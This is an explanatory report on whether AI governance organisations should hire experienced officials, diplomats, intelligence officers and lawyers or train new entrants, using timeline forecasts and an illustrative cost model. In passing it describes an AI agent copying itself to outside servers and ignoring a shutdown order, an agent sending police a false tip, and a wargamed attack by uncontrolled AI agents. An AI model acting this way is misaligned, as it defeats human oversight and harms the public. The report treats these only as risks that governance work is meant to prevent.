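# Recruiting experienced national security, legal and policy professionals into AI governance

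## AI governance work and the people it recruits from other fields

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. People in the field work for government agencies, legislatures, think tanks, AI companies and foundations. Some trained for it as students, while others joined after careers as diplomats, intelligence officers, arms-control negotiators or lawyers.

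### A working week in three jobs

An analyst at a Washington think tank might want the government to make companies test their most powerful models before release. Which evaluations a developer should have to run before deploying a model is one of the hard questions policymakers bring to outside researchers, according to *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. To draft a rule, the analyst has to decide which models it covers, who runs the tests, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result. She also has to find out whether any agency has the legal power to enforce the rule and which members of Congress might back it. She spends her week reading, talking to engineers and congressional staff, and redrafting after colleagues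 find problems in the last version. The result is a paper such as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions. Several experts warned 80,000 Hours that much research of this kind may prove useless, and even when a rule passes, it is hard to tell whether a given paper influenced it.

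Officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing unit for advanced models, arrange tests with AI companies. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies take part voluntarily, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, so an evaluation starts with an agreement. One team manages those agreements, and others run the tests on cyber attack, chemistry and biology, and general capability. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* announced three new agreements. These let government evaluators examine models before and after public release, the trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that month. Developers often provide a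 version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do even where it would normally refuse. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

Much of this work is negotiation and paperwork. When NIST advertised for someone to manage partnerships with AI companies, it looked for a social scientist. At the senior grade, it wanted someone who had negotiated formal partnerships, overseen the drafting of legal documents and brought people to consensus on controversial technical matters. A former diplomat or government lawyer could plausibly have this experience, though NIST named neither profession. The official's influence is still limited. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings.

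Policy employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, work on the company's own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety policy, covers a roadmap of safety work, the company's risk reports on its models, outside reviewers and internal governance. Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, a job advertisement from mid-2026, describes a continuous cycle of capability evaluations, risk reports, checks that safeguards are ready, and board decisions. In practice somebody has to get results from the evaluation team, have the security team confirm what it has built, and write all of it up. The policy also changes often. Version 3.2, in April 2026, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request external review of risk reports, and by 8 July the company had reached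 version 3.4. Another Anthropic advertisement describes work in product policy, where staff study how people might misuse a new feature, design tests for it and draft recommendations.

### What the work is about

All three of these people are concerned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable were examples in mid-2026, when, according to Transformer, the US administration imposed export controls on both. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now, so a rule that names particular models quickly becomes outdated.

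AI timelines are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level, such as being able to automate AI research. They have shortened in the career advice that people in this field read. An older guide, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, said powerful systems might arrive "in the next few decades". A newer one, *The US AI policy landscape*, says that readers who expect the most important policy decisions within three to five years should move into AI-focused work sooner than they otherwise would.

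Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as a mass-casualty attack or human extinction. The standard example is an AI model that helps a small group make a biological weapon the group could not have made alone. CAISI's chemical and biological team works partly on measuring how close models are to being able to give that help.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot easily stop them. An example would be an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its operator has ordered it to shut down. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. That would count as loss of control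 only if the agent's operators had not wanted it to act that way and could not easily have stopped it.

Whom an employer should hire depends partly on which of these dangers worries it most. *The US AI policy landscape* pairs catastrophic misuse with insurance and liability rules, which make companies pay when their systems cause serious harm. It pairs an AI takeover with mandatory safety evaluations and funding for research to make systems easier to audit. An organisation focused on misuse therefore needs people who know tort law and insurance, while one focused on takeover needs people who can specify a test and get a company to submit to it.

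### Who employs them

Government agencies offer the widest range of posts. In the United States, the Commerce Department contains NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on chips. The Energy, Defense and State departments and the intelligence agencies also do AI work. They need people with either technical expertise or skill in moving a decision through a bureaucracy, and often a security clearance as well. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior post takes so long, but suggests that the civil service can suit people who already have standing elsewhere. Experience matters even more at the White House, where most staff arrive after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank.

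CAISI itself is currently a poor place for recruits to apply. None of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026, and the Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year. The budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is about eight times as large according to the Associated Press and almost six times as large according to Transformer.

Legislatures need people who can learn a subject fast and keep a politician's trust. In Congress, a member's personal staff cover everything that reaches the office, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting. Nearly all these jobs are partisan. They are relatively open to young people because many require only a bachelor's degree and promotion can come quickly. State legislatures move faster than Congress, and 80,000 Hours considers jobs there less competitive.

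80,000 Hours regards prior research experience as the most important qualification for jobs at think tanks and research non-profits, followed by time spent in policy and deep knowledge of a subject. Salaries varied widely across three listings on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. *Research Analyst*, a Washington post on AI security and military applications, offered $72,000 to $80,000. *Research Fellow, Artificial Intelligence*, a senior role at a foreign-policy think tank in New York, offered $100,000 to $120,000. *Technical Governance Researcher*, a role analysing AI policies and standards, offered $120,000 to $200,000. Three listings are too few to describe the whole market, but a recruiter should not assume that a long policy career earns a higher salary than technical skill.

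AI companies need people who can run a safety policy as well as write one, and they badly need security specialists. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the openings at AI companies called for information-security skills. People who join a company to reduce risk may end up helping to build more capable systems, a drawback that mostly does not apply to the other employers.

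Foundations pay for much of the rest. *Talent Constraints* reports an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, together distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They have to judge proposals quickly, spot errors and know who is competent to do what. Critics complain that people who fund AI policy have seldom done advocacy themselves. One grantmaker, who had started young according to the review, answered that experienced outsiders do not always turn out well and that a young person who shares the foundation's aims is usually a better choice.

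### Experienced recruits and new entrants

That dispute concerns two kinds of hire. An experienced recruit is someone who moves into AI governance after roughly eight or more years in government, the military, diplomacy, intelligence, law or policy. A new entrant is a student or early-career person who trains for AI governance from the start. The eight-year line is a convention, and many people fit neither category, such as someone who spent three years on a congressional staff before joining a think tank.

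Experienced recruits come mainly from four professions, and a recruiter who treats them as one pool will write bad job descriptions.

Officials and diplomats know how a government reaches a decision and how to get parties with opposed interests to sign the same text. A former official may have spent a career implementing rules inside one department, while a diplomat has spent one persuading people they had no authority over. CAISI's partnership work requires some of both kinds of experience.

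Military and intelligence officers have planned operations or judged an adversary's abilities from partial evidence, usually with classified material. The closest match in AI governance is work such as assessing foreign AI systems at CAISI or protecting a company's models from theft. Running a unit and writing an intelligence assessment are different skills, though, and an officer may have only one.

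Arms-control specialists are a much smaller group. They negotiate limits on weapons and work out the monitoring and inspections that let each side check the other's compliance. Some are diplomats, and others are physicists or engineers. No treaty yet provides for inspections of frontier AI development, so those who work on AI mostly design arrangements that governments might later adopt.

Lawyers turn an aim into text that a court will uphold and an agency can enforce. All five types of employer use lawyers, for work on statutes, export controls, liability, contracts with testers or grant conditions. As in other fields, litigators and specialists in administrative law (the law of what agencies may do) are not interchangeable.

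There is little public evidence on how much employers want any of these people. *Talent Constraints* found "close to zero" public information on the hiring needs of governance organisations. It relies on unpublished data for its finding that these organisations want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Its author acknowledges having been around the field for four months at the time.

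### How the staffing changed

Before 2020 the field was small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts only a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, including those in technical research as well as governance. It gives no ages, so the common view that people in the field were young rests on indirect evidence, such as the student groups many of them came from. MATS, now a leading research fellowship, began as a part-time project by Stanford students. Some experienced professionals did enter the field early. In 2019 Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that worked on chip export controls when most policymakers were not thinking about AI. He later advised the president on technology and national security. The National Security Commission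 on AI, which Congress had created in 2018, brought other established figures to the subject.

*How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* recounts that interest in regulating AI grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2025, more than a thousand people were working full-time in the field. Governments had set up testing institutes that needed managers, and AI companies had begun to hire former officials. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, became interim director of AISI. In 2026, President Trump put his serving director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Recruitment below that level still favours young and technical people. Kairos and Constellation, two training organisations in the field, estimate that fellowships will produce around 2,000 AI safety researchers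 in 2026 but only about 300 people for all other roles. 80,000 Hours says the field has many early-career people and few experienced managers.

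## Choosing between experienced hires and new entrants when timelines may be short

An AI policy organisation with money for new staff can hire a few former officials or train a larger number of graduates. The usual case for the officials starts from AI timelines:

1. Governments and AI companies will make the most important decisions about advanced AI within the next few years.
2. New entrants need several years to acquire the knowledge, reputation and contacts that would let them influence those decisions.
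3. People with long careers in government, law or diplomacy need much less time.
4. So organisations and their funders should move money from training new entrants towards recruiting experienced people.

Successif, an organisation that advises mid-career professionals who want to change field, made an early version of this argument when it announced its AI programme in 2023. It said that shortened timelines made it essential to bring in professionals who could start work without years of study, and that these people could also manage and mentor others and would bring their networks with them. The argument may still be right, but Successif assumed that experienced people would become useful quickly and gave no figures for how long its clients took. It was also offering a service to the people it recommended.

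The conclusion also depends on a premise about cost, which is missing from the argument. If a former ambassador costs ten times as much as a graduate, an organisation might do better with ten graduates, even if most of them aren't ready in time. "Within the next few years" is also a guess, and a recruiter who thinks it probable still has to consider what happens to her hires if it turns out to be wrong.

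### A model with invented figures

A small calculation using only invented figures illustrates how speed, cost and timing trade off. Its results are not evidence about real hires.

Suppose a senior hire takes half a year to become useful and costs 2 units of money, while a junior takes four years and costs 1. Once useful, each produces 1 unit of value a year until the decisions arrive, and nothing afterwards. If the decisions arrive T years from now, the value per unit of cost is:

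- for the senior, (T − 0.5) / 2
- for the junior, T − 4, or zero if T is less than 4

The senior and junior hires are equally good choices when T is 7.5 years. The senior hire is better if the decisions come sooner, and the junior hire is better if they come later.

Nobody knows how long AI timelines are, so a recruiter has to assign probabilities to several. She might give a 40% chance to two years, 30% to five and 30% to twelve.

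| Years until the decisions | Probability | Senior: value per unit of cost | Junior: value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 30% | 2.25 | 1 |
| 12 | 30% | 5.75 | 8 |
| Weighted average | | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The senior and the junior tie, which seems odd at first because the recruiter thinks it 70% likely that the decisions will come within five years, and her average wait is 5.9 years, well short of 7.5 years. If she had planned only for that average date, she would have scored the senior at 2.7 and the junior at 1.9.

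The junior catches up because her contribution cannot fall below zero. If the decisions come in two years, she contributes nothing, but if they come in twelve, she has eight useful years at half the price. The twelve-year scenario accounts for 2.4 of her 2.7 points and 1.7 of the senior's, since the senior also keeps working through it. Long scenarios weigh heavily in any calculation of this kind because they contain more years of useful work.

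Small changes to the assumptions break the tie. If the senior needs a full year to become useful, her score falls to 2.45, below the junior's. If she can learn the field in weeks, as some in the field claim is possible, her score rises to about 2.9. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the twelve-year case to the two-year case also favours the senior, by 2.2 to 1.9. The junior's training time has a larger effect than any of these, and shortening it from four years to three brings the junior's score to 3.3.

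The hardest assumption to defend is that both people produce the same amount each year. Someone who has run a regulator's rule-writing office may well get more done than a recent graduate. If she produces a quarter more, her score rises to 3.4. But if one senior hire in four is a bad fit and produces nothing, the average falls to 2.0. Either change has a larger effect than doubling her start-up time. A recruiter would therefore gain more from checking references carefully than from settling whether a former official needs six months or twelve to get started.

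The model also spreads value evenly over the years. If instead the only thing that counts is having a competent person in post on the day of the decision, the senior scores 0.5 per unit of cost, because she is ready in all three scenarios but costs 2. The junior scores 0.6, because she is ready in two of them. So even a recruiter who cares only about that day has no automatic reason to prefer the senior.

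### What forecasters expect

If counting starts in October 2026, the break-even point falls in spring 2034. Some forecasts put advanced AI before that date and others put it after, in some cases long after.

The shortest timelines come from people who extrapolate recent progress in software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Both men had moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in the space of three months, partly because they now thought the length of software task an AI can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. A junior hire who starts today and needs four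 years to become effective would be ready too late by either date.

The result also depends on the spread of the forecast, though, which a median doesn't show. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly in a further update in August. Brendan Halstead, its third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves 20% for dates beyond the break-even point. If these blocks of 60%, 20% and 20% fall at two, five and twelve years, the senior scores 2.05 and the junior 1.8. If the last block falls at twenty years instead, the junior wins by 3.4 to 2.85. Even for someone with fairly short timelines, the choice can therefore depend on how likely they think it is that an automated coder will arrive as late as the 2040s.

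The group also said in August that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. People who work in AI governance are partly trying to make that assumption false. If they succeed, the forecast dates move later and the case for training new entrants gets stronger.

Company leaders have shortened their timelines, as the AI Futures Project has. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human intelligence in all areas, in two to three years, down from the five to ten he gave in December 2025. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments take the subject seriously, so recruiters should not assume the shift purely reflects a change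 in his beliefs.

The best-known long forecast comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. "Superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events, gave 2047. If AGI is 24 years away, as the experts' median date implies, the junior in the model scores about 20 and the senior about 12.

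The institute counts a system as AGI only if it beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could transform software engineering, or help someone build a weapon, many years before it met that test. A governance recruiter should therefore use earlier dates than the panel's, even if the panel is right about AGI.

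The panel may also have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. By 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months left in the year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd's scores are a reason to move the panel's date earlier, but they do not establish by how much, because being wrong about a benchmark in 2026 does not show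 how wrong someone is about the whole economy in 2050.

The philosopher Toby Ord falls between these groups. He told Robert Wiblin in August that his median for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress, was 2038. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He wanted governments to prepare for early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. For a recruiter, that would mean hiring both experienced professionals and new entrants. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five types of expert and finds that all have shortened their estimates and that none looks especially reliable.

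T in the model is the time until the important decisions, which none of these people is forecasting. A legislature could require testing of frontier models well before anyone builds an automated coder, or only after a disaster. The decisions will also come at different times. A think tank that expects a vote on a bill next spring has a T of half a year for that bill, whatever it believes about AGI, and needs someone who can already draft amendments. The same think tank might reasonably expect to be arguing about data centre inspections in 2036.

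### Where an extra person or an extra dollar does most

In the model, a year of useful work is worth the same in every scenario. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) drops that assumption. The note defines "leverage" as the impact a strategy would have if a given timeline were true, regardless of how likely that timeline is. It compares worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

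For work to prevent an AI takeover, Forethought thinks people who know the field well and can start immediately have the most leverage if timelines are short. There would be little time to set up new projects or train researchers, so capable people would be in short supply. Funders, however, can achieve more if they have until about 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Forethought also thinks outreach to high school and college students is much less valuable on a 2027 timeline than on a 2035 or 2045 one. For work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, it tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more.

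Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover is 30 to 50% more valuable if automation arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it more likely that a small group will seize control. Someone should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if she can reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30 to 50% more in that scenario. For example, if she could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would need to reduce it by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed people already doing the work can do this.

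Forethought calls the piece containing these numbers a rough research note, and one of its two estimators describes several inputs as "illegible guesses". Both say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have made the short-timeline future look the most valuable. They care less about the figures than about the general point that one should consider how good a future without a takeover would be, as well as how far one can reduce the risk of a takeover.

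This argument is an imperfect case for senior hiring, though people cite others like it for that purpose. The people Forethought expects to have the most leverage in 2027 already understand AI risk. A colonel who retires this autumn would have to learn about it first, unless she has worked on it before. The end of 2027 is fourteen months away, so even six months of learning would use up more than 40% of the time. The note is a better reason to move existing staff onto urgent work than to recruit outsiders. It also weakens the fourth step of the original argument as it applies to foundations. If a funder's money does most good around 2035, the funder has a reason to pay for slow training, and that reason does not apply to a policy team filling one urgent vacancy.

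Forethought adds that work aimed at short timelines can still be useful if timelines turn out to be long, because it leaves behind a group of people who can move on to other problems. This helps the case for experienced recruits, who can still contribute after 2030. Training new entrants for long timelines is less useful if timelines turn out to be short, because a student who has just begun a four-year apprenticeship can do very little about a decision next year.

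### How good is the evidence of a senior shortage?

Most of the evidence that the field lacks senior people concerns technical research. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented juniors and too few people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so organisations hire only people who can work with little guidance and turn away promising candidates who would need more. Extra money does not quickly solve this. Some larger employers were also unable to get more posts approved by their own bureaucracy.

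These employers want senior people who can choose a research question and judge other people's experiments. A former ambassador cannot do this, so a shortage of research supervisors is not a reason to hire her. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions and notes that he did fewer interviews about governance.

The governance interviewees did say that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy gets made. They thought people learn much of this only by working in government, so one remedy is to hire former officials. Teichman also suggests placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks while they are still learning. If that cut the junior's four years to three, it would help more in the model than any plausible improvement in how fast a senior gets started.

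*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the April 2026 review, also finds that senior people are scarce. Its account of research relies on Teichman's interviews, and its author warns that much of the material comes from a few prolific sources, including MATS. The review and the interviews should therefore not count as independent confirmation. The review's author is less certain about governance than about any other part of the field.

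On governance, the review gives a rough picture of the junior supply. It counts some 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance roles, and its guess is that they turn out a few hundred people a year. Most had plenty of applicants, yet at least a few took fewer people than they had room for. Perhaps too few applicants met the basic requirements, or the programmes may be bad at recognising good candidates, which the review treats as a serious possibility.

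For operations jobs, such as running an organisation's finances, programmes or hiring, the review reports anecdotal evidence that employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but that the market "mostly offers well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". According to the review, organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, because the work is much the same anywhere, but struggle to do so for jobs managing programmes or staff, which require an understanding of the field. Recruiters could also judge policy jobs by how much knowledge of the field they require. A lawyer who reviews contracts needs little background in AI risk, while a policy director who decides which bills to support needs a great deal.

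The review also suggests that leadership shortages may be partly hidden. When an organisation cannot find a director, a researcher may take the job out of duty, so the post no longer appears vacant even though nobody has filled it well. One reader, however, disputed the claim that almost nobody outside AI safety knows how to build up a field. The reader pointed out that environmental, labour and religious movements have done this for generations, and that perhaps recruiters were looking in the wrong places. If so, part of the shortage comes from poor searching, which a modest budget could improve.

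### Scarcity, succession and automation

If senior people are scarce, each one is more valuable but also harder to recruit, so the model's figure of 2 units per senior hire may be too low. If it takes 3 units, a senior hire's score falls from 2.7 to 1.8 and the break-even point moves from 7.5 years to 5.75.

Salary is only one of the drawbacks of hiring experienced professionals. The employers Teichman interviewed put the most trust in people they or a respected colleague had worked with. A former official from outside the field has nobody to vouch for her in that way, so the employer has to spend longer assessing her or accept a bigger risk. A serving official who can shape an agency's AI rules may also have more influence where she is than at a think tank that writes comments on them. A grantmaker interviewed for the April review similarly said that when senior AI safety people move into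 grantmaking, the loss to their old work can outweigh the gain to the new.

Another worry is that an organisation that stops training juniors today will have no seniors of its own in ten years. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field came, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, a group would grow to between two and six times its size over the eight years between Forethought's first two scenarios. Such growth depends on people who join early and then train others, and later spending cannot make up for the lost years.

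However, governments, armies and law firms train experienced people at their own expense and will still be doing so in 2035, so the AI governance field does not have to produce every negotiator it will need. Other employers will not produce people with ten years' experience in AI governance itself. The strength of this worry therefore depends on how much that experience adds, which depends largely on how fast an outsider can learn.

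Some juniors also leave. MATS reports that 80% of participants in its programme before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and less prestigious programmes probably keep fewer, according to the April review. An 80% rate would lower the junior's score in the model from 2.7 to about 2.2. Senior recruits presumably leave too, but there is no comparable figure for them.

Teichman's interviewees complained most that juniors need seniors, so the two kinds of hire are not simply rivals. If each junior takes up a tenth of a senior colleague's time during her four years of training, counting that lost work against her lowers her score to about 2.4, below the senior's. An organisation with nobody able to supervise should therefore probably make a senior hire first, even if it expects long timelines. One whose senior staff have time to spare may gain more from another junior than from another senior.

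AI tools could change the comparison again. Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They said experienced engineers can spot and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that colleagues later have to rewrite. A policy team could easily run into the same problem. An AI model can draft a memo on an agency's powers in minutes, but someone has to notice if it relies on a statute that does not apply.

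Automating routine work would hurt juniors in a way the model does not capture. The hypothetical junior produces nothing for four years, so her employer would lose little, but she may lose the job in which she would have learned to do better work. However, the same tools might help her learn faster, and some of a policy analyst's work, such as winning the trust of a committee's staff, does not look easy to automate. The interviewees expected more demand for people who deal with others and who can turn technical findings into policy.

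These are expectations, mostly from technical employers. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's previous report, from 2024, had held up, MATS Research replied that it had not specifically checked, but its impression was that they had pointed in the right direction.

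## What officials, diplomats and intelligence veterans bring, and what they lack

An experienced recruit is worth her higher cost only if she can use much of what she gained in her old job in the new one. She brings skills, such as drafting inspection clauses, that she keeps for years, as well as the contacts and credibility that came with her post. She usually lacks technical knowledge that a graduate trained in the field would have.

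### Skills that carry over

Officials know how to get a policy approved and funded. A proposal that touches several departments has to survive objections from each and fit into a budget that agencies start preparing well over a year ahead. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, describes a task that needs this experience: enabling the US government to bring in outside AI experts within days of a crisis, when hiring typically takes months. Its proposals include new hiring powers, a faster clearance process and a reserve of experts who already hold security clearances. An AI researcher could work out which experts the reserve needs, but a former budget or personnel official is more likely to know which department could run it and which hiring rules would get in the way.

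In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, who oversaw operations, modernisation and resources as Secretary of the Army, would become its Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. The job is largely about helping governments and their allies use AI for security, which is different from limiting the dangers of AI.

If the United States and China agreed to limit some kinds of AI training, they would need diplomats and arms-control specialists to settle what each side declares, who inspects it and what happens after a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons in earlier agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological security and on export controls. It compares each agreement's purpose, powers and governance, and the cases in which countries broke it. A former inspector could add what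 treaty texts leave out, such as how a host government can delay an inspection without formally refusing it.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became Anthropic's first global affairs chief in August 2026, comes fairly close to this profile. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, he had led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and co-chaired a task force on US national security and nuclear proliferation. But he has not spent his career negotiating arms control, and is also a former California Supreme Court justice and White House aide. Public examples of career negotiators who have moved into AI governance are hard to find, perhaps because there is no AI treaty to negotiate.

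An AI company that wants to stop a foreign service from stealing its models needs counter-espionage officers, who look for spies and the insiders who help them. A government needs officers skilled in threat assessment to help it decide which kinds of misuse to worry about. Good assessments include weak attackers and neglected targets. A former US security chief quoted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* imagined a group without the best models losing control of its own AI agents, which then attack a poorly protected water or food system. One intelligence veteran who moved into AI governance is the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, who became AISI's interim director, but a recruiter can infer little from his case about how a veteran without a background in AI would do.

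Some military officers have worked in test and evaluation, where they try out equipment before the services rely on it. They learn to ask whether a system works for a tired operator with bad data as well as for the engineers who built it. This is useful in AI governance, where many evaluations test a model alone on a fixed set of questions. Perry's *Trust but Verify* applies a military approach to language models that might support commanders' decisions, scoring them for character, competence and control. Under such a scheme, a very competent model can score below a weaker one if the evaluator gives the most weight to keeping a human in charge. The paper is part of a series from the Air Force Fellows programme, which sends a few experienced officers to civilian institutions for a year. Because the move is temporary, it isn't evidence of how officers do after they leave the service.

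### How long standing lasts

A former official can often get a meeting by calling an old colleague. The colleague will eventually leave too, and a new administration may distrust anyone who worked for the last one. The former official's knowledge of how a budget moves through the department will still be useful after she loses this access.

Cuéllar's case suggests that useful contacts can also come from outside a person's former posts. He had served in Barack Obama's White House, and Anthropic gave him the task of finding common ground with the Trump administration, which had blacklisted the company's technology at the Pentagon earlier that year. Several years earlier, he had become friends with Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, and the two had started holding bipartisan lunches. Cass told Reuters that Cuéllar would be open-minded towards the administration's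 positions. Cass was praising a friend who had just been hired, so his comments are not evidence that the appointment worked.

Nobody appears to have measured how fast contacts lose their value for people who move into AI governance. The rate probably depends on who the contacts are. Political appointees may all leave on the same day, while career civil servants can stay for decades. A recruit known for her knowledge of a subject should also keep her reputation longer than one known for her title.

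In the previous section's model, which uses invented figures, a senior hire's output stays constant. Suppose instead that 40% of it comes from her contacts and disappears two years after she starts. Her score then falls from 2.7 to 1.9, while the junior's stays at 2.7. The loss makes no difference if the important decisions are certain to come within those two years. An employer that hires someone mainly for her contacts is therefore in effect betting that those decisions will come soon.

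### What they usually lack

A 2025 exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, gives some idea of where security experience helps and where it falls short. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Participants first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

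The participants quickly saw that the right response depended on who had attacked. They also identified steps worth taking regardless of the attacker, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They had much more trouble with the AI itself. They wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar model rapidly, but were unsure what form it should take and noted that most people able to do this analysis worked in the private sector. They also did not know what goals a rogue agent might have or how to communicate with it.

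This is weak evidence about officials in particular. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, and the others were analysts. RAND also had no comparison group of AI researchers, who might have struggled just as much. But the difficulty fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that most expertise in AI security sits outside government.

Four gaps matter most for someone who has to write or judge AI policy.

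Many recruits do not know how developers train models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then train it further to give the kinds of answer they prefer. Nobody can yet reliably predict from the weights what the model will do. An official used to approving aircraft software might order a company to delete the part of a model that helps people make pathogens, when there is usually no separate part to delete. The company could train the model to refuse such requests, but a persistent user might still get around the refusal.

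A second common mistake is to read too much into an evaluation. A model that breaks into a computer system during a test clearly has some ability to do so, but when a model fails, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. A minister who takes a failed attempt as proof of safety could approve a release too early.

Success on a test can mislead people too. In February 2026, the US Army War College gave an AI system a mock oral examination on military strategy and organisational culture, and it earned an A-minus. The college designed its marking scheme for senior officers. When an officer answers well, the examiners can reasonably assume she also has years of command experience, but they cannot assume this about a model. A defence ministry that put the model on a planning staff because of its grade would be relying on abilities the examination did not test.

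Newcomers may also overestimate how well developers can predict a model's abilities. Developers can often predict how much a larger training run will reduce a model's average error, but are much worse at predicting which practical skills the model will gain. Users can also make a finished model more capable by connecting it to better software tools. Someone who has spent years buying ships or aircraft is used to a specification that describes the product before delivery, and might therefore write a rule that sorts models once, by the computing power used to train them, and never requires another test.

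Finally, a study of what AI models can do may be obsolete before a journal publishes it, whereas research on how officers behave under stress may stay useful for decades. An official who does not realise how quickly AI results go out of date might cite a 2023 test of GPT-4 to argue that AI gives little help to hackers, and leave a hospital network unprepared for the models that attackers have now.

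### Experiments on how security professionals judge AI

Knowing the facts about AI does not guarantee good judgement about it. Christopher Whyte, who teaches at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, tested how practitioners act when AI is involved in a crisis. According to the school, almost 700 people who work in homeland security or emergency management in the United States, Germany, Slovenia and the United Kingdom played his simulation game. They had to respond to interference by a foreign government under one of three conditions: no AI, AI that gave limited help to human analysts, or AI tools that visibly shaped how the crisis developed.

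Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, found that participants became wary and less willing to act assertively when AI shaped events, but not when AI was absent or only helped the analysts. The effect varied with participants' training. The effect disappeared among those who believed AI could fully replace them at work, and education did much less to steer this group towards prudent choices.

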